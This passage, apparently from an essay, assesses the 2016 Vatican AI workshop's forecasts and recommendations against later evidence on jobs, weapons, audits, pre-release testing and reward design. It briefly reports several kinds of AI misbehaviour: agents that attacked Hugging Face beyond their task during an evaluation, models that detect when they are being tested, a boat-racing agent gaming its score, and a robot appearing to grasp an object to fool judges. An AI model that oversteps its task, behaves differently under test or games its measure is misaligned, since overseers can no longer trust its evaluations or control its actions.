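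LeCun was therefore right that AI would make a difference in this field, but he had compared machines with radiologists, while the trial compared radiologists who used AI with those who did not. The trial fits Hassabis's idea of AI as a tool for experts better than the idea of AI as a replacement for them, although an interim analysis found that AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

The signatories hoped AI would help manage energy. DeepMind had announced in the summer of 2016 that its software cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. The signatories did not consider how much electricity AI itself would need. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

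### Weapons

The warning about an arms race followed an open letter against a race in autonomous weapons, which Hawking, Hassabis and LeCun had signed in July 2015. Governments were also already discussing such weapons at the United Nations.

Those talks reached their first real step after 13 years, when governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

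The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite its drone programmes, to begin work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026). Armed forces are competing in military AI, and the signatories' forecast of an arms race looks good, though the term has no agreed definition by which to judge it. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) also has sections on AI weapons and on unemployment.

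### Jobs and profits

The signatories made their boldest claim about jobs, writing that millions "are being lost to computerized devices", but they gave no figures. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) estimated that industrial robots eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs in the United States from 1990 to 2007. A worldwide total in the millions is plausible, since that estimate covers only one country and one kind of computerised device. But the signatories did not mention that technology also creates jobs, and American unemployment was below 5 per cent when they met.

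Studies of newer AI's effects on work reached different results in 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers and found no significant effect on pay or hours. Both findings may be correct, since employers can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of their existing staff. Both studies also predate the AI agents that can do a day's programming alone, so neither is a good guide to AI's future effects on work.

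The signatories also feared that with AI in companies' hands, its revenues might "no longer be redistributed equitably". LeCun and Hassabis signed even though they worked for two of those companies. AI companies have since become very large, but their revenues alone don't show whether this fear came true, because redistribution also depends on wages, taxes and public spending.

### Children and the will to work

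Arber called his worry about work "an ethical aspect" and asked, "do we want that or not?" He considered thinking and solving problems to be among the duties of a human life, so a society in which machines did the thinking would lose something he valued, even if everyone had a good income.

A related fear in the Final Statement is that people may lose motivation where AI is superior. Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom AlphaGo beat, retired in 2019, explaining that even the best player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated". But others kept playing. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023), a study of 5.8 million moves by professional players, found that their decisions became markedly better after AI surpassed them.

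AI's effect on schoolchildren seems to depend a lot on how it is set up. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The experiment measured short-term exam results, not brain development. Chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so no study has yet been able to follow children who grew up with them into adulthood.

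## What the participants asked for, and what was done

The Final Statement ends with one paragraph of recommendations. The signatories wanted AI directed to the greater good, and they asked governments to take "new measures" to manage an industrial revolution, though they named none. They gave scientists and engineers the "primary responsibility" for making AI safe. Their more specific requests concerned ethics boards in companies, evaluation by outsiders, tests before release, and the goals people give AI systems. They often did not say who should act. For example, they called for outside boards and suggested that tests "could become a prerequisite" for release, but did not say who would appoint the boards' members or impose the tests.

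### Company boards and the Partnership on AI

In praising company ethics boards and non-profit bodies working on standards, two of the signatories were in effect praising their own employers. According to Angelus News, Hassabis had established DeepMind's ethics board to keep research from getting out of hand, and LeCun had helped set up the Partnership on AI, whose founders included Facebook and Google. But both men also signed the call for evaluation by people their employers would not control.

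DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014, but the company never published the members' names. Alex Hern of *The Guardian* was still asking for them eight weeks after the workshop, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the journalist Hal Hodson reported that a legal agreement would give the board, rather than Google, control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. In 2021, however, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for more independence, and that a council of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

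DeepMind came closer to outside scrutiny in health care. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals, and the panel published annual reports. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team. Google announced an outside council on AI in March 2019 and cancelled it nine days later, after employees objected to one of the members.

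In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. A company can abolish its board or rewrite its principles, so neither can restrain it for long against its will.

The Partnership on AI has lasted longer. Apple joined in 2017, and the members also include universities and charities. The Partnership has published guidance on labelling AI-made video and on releasing powerful models safely, but it cannot make its members follow this guidance. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 and said it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes. That is one member's judgement. Companies would probably have been less willing to join if the Partnership had been able to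 impose rules on them.

### Evaluation by outsiders

The signatories asked for "external civil boards" to evaluate all technologies, including military ones, repeatedly and openly. The nearest equivalents today are government institutes and independent evaluators, which differ in how much information they can access.

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Companies agree to give it access to their models, sometimes before release, and this access can go well beyond a customer's. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute described testing whether two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, could break into a simulated company network. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Both are external and civilian, but they belong to governments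 that also want their AI industries to succeed.

The non-profit METR has seen much of Anthropic's internal evidence. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that the company's models would pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. METR's best guess was that the catastrophic risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers cannot check that judgment against the withheld examples, so this external evaluation was only partly transparent.

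The signatories did not discuss the drawbacks of full transparency. A published method for getting a model to attack a network could help criminals, and details of a company's research could help its rivals. Evaluators could instead publish only their conclusions and give the evidence to a regulator, but only if the regulator had the right to see it.

None of these bodies has a public remit to inspect the armed forces' own AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each state does this itself and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol. Its own rules require senior Pentagon officials to review many autonomous weapons before the forces develop or use them, but those officials belong to the organisation that wants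 the weapons. The signatories' request for civil boards with access to military technology has therefore largely not been met. Armed forces have a reason to resist it, since an open evaluation would reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy.

### Tests before release

The signatories compared ethical and safety tests for AI with crash tests for vehicles, but did not say which system of car regulation they had in mind. In Europe, an authority has to approve a new type of car before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards.

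The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, are now closer to the American system for cars. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks, but they do not need permission to release them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers. The fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

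Illinois has passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit differs from a crash test because a company could release several models between audits.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Europe's rules for cars.

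| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Developers test the most powerful models; the Commission can evaluate them and restrict their sale |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; takes effect in 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The government approves advanced models before release |
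| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |

The signatories also suggested testing for racial prejudice, which New York City has required for automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers there may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, by comparing how often it selects people of different races and sexes. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Many of the others may not have needed one, but the law leaves employers so much room to decide whether it applies to them that an outsider can't tell who is breaking it.

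Testing AI is also harder than testing cars. A crash test takes place in a closed building, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such testing as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, rules about release would not cover harm a model does during testing.

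A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. Car regulators have had this problem too. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

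### Value functions

The signatories' warning about value functions also mentioned "unexpected biases". A measure of success is usually only a substitute for what people want, so a system may maximise the measure in a way that nobody wanted.

OpenAI published a clear example three weeks after the workshop, in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the measure of success. Human players try to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

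Some invented numbers show why this happens. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that hits them all and finishes gets 400 points, and its race is over. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every five seconds, for 30 points. After 14 circles, or 70 seconds, it has 420 points and can keep scoring. Even if finishing earned a bonus of 1,000 points, the circling boat would pass the finisher's 1,400 points in just under four minutes. A more capable program would not solve the problem and might find the lagoon sooner. The researchers have to choose a better measure or stop the boat from circling.

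The same mistake can harm people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

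Dehaene raised the problem more generally when he told Harris that machines needed "ethical controls". He feared a world full of machines that "don't share our intuitions of what should be a better world". A control could be a rule that forbids some actions, such as ramming another boat, regardless of the score. Giving machines our intuitions is more ambitious because it requires a measure of what people care about, including things they have never written down.

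In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to learn such a measure from people. They showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and trained a program to predict the answers. A simulated robot then learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had defined a backflip for it. Developers later used this method to train chatbots. But human approval is also only a substitute for what people want. In one trial, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the judges to have grasped it.

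The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their tasks but continued. Dehaene's "extremely important goal" therefore requires more than teaching a machine the rules.

### The Vatican's later work on AI

The Academy held a workshop on AI and democracy in March 2018. In May 2019 it held a conference on robotics and AI with its sister body, the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. Gomes (2019), in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, reported that the participants would consider rich and poor countries, young and old people, and the changing character of war. According to VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, the participants included Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, who called for regulation of autonomous weapons and of the political use of personal data.

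*Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (edited by von Braun, Archer and colleagues, 2021), the book that came out of the 2019 conference, lists the 2016 workshop in its acknowledgements as a related earlier meeting. Dehaene, Singer, Léna and Sánchez Sorondo, who had all signed the Final Statement, contributed chapters. The introduction repeats parts of the Final Statement almost word for word, including its remarks on cognitive limitations, lost jobs and the developing brain. The editors said they drew partly on the 2019 conference's concluding statement, so the wording may have reached the book through that text.

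The editors changed the strength of some recommendations. Ethical and safety tests "could" become a condition of release in the 2016 wording, which the book changes to "should". The editors also weakened the signatories' call for external civil boards, which in the book "should be considered". The book is more specific about profits and weapons. It suggests that governments could tax robots, since human labour is already taxed, and it opposes deploying lethal autonomous weapons that work without supervision.

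The Vatican's best-known initiative on AI came from a different body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, which works mainly on bioethics. The Dialog's *Robotics needs ethical guidelines, speakers say at Vatican meeting* (2019) covered the academy's February 2019 workshop on the ethics of robotics. The academy held another workshop, "The 'good' algorithm?", on 26 and 27 February 2020, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). This led to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary charter whose principles include transparency, inclusion and impartiality. The first signers were Brad Smith of Microsoft and John Kelly III of IBM, according to Paoline's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both companies had helped to found the Partnership on AI. Signing the Rome Call does not submit a company to inspection, so it is closer to the company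 initiatives that the 2016 signatories welcomed than to the outside evaluation they requested.

Francis wrote a speech for the same assembly (Holy See, 2020). He warned that "knowledge and wealth accumulate in a few hands", which was similar to the signatories' concern about profits. He also said it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and he wanted intermediate bodies to represent users and educators. The 2016 signatories had put more weight on scientists and engineers, although their civil boards could have served a similar purpose.

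The Vatican also learned about AI outside the workshop. According to de la Fuente's *Todos los caminos conducen a Roma*, the Holy See (the Church's central government) became aware of AI's importance through the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings with scientists, engineers, business people and philosophers. Business leaders also took their concerns directly to Francis. Later Vatican documents could therefore have addressed the same subjects without drawing on the Academy's workshop.

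The Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, does not cite the 2016 workshop in any of its 215 footnotes, though one cites a speech Francis gave to the Academy in September 2024. The note's account of the mind is far from Dehaene's, which is based on functions. It states that AI can perform tasks but does not have "the ability to think", and that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". On weapons, the note calls for the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" and repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

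In his September speech, *Address of Pope Francis to the Plenary Assembly* (2024), Francis said that the Academy was working to propose regulations for AI, but he did not mention the workshop. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences then held two meetings in 2025. Catholic World Report's *Vatican conference examines artificial intelligence implications for democracy, justice* (2025) covered the first, which more than 60 people attended in March. In October, 50 experts met at the Casina Pio IV and discussed regulation and an arms race in AI. Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* (2025) reports that speakers wanted people to keep final authority over AI, but does not mention the 2016 workshop.

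Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* followed in May 2026. Leo called for robust regulation and wanted developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). The text on the Vatican website includes sections on AI governance and the role of schools. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reported that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. Many governments and researchers were calling for regulation by then, so the encyclical's resemblance to the 2016 recommendations is not evidence that Leo drew on them.
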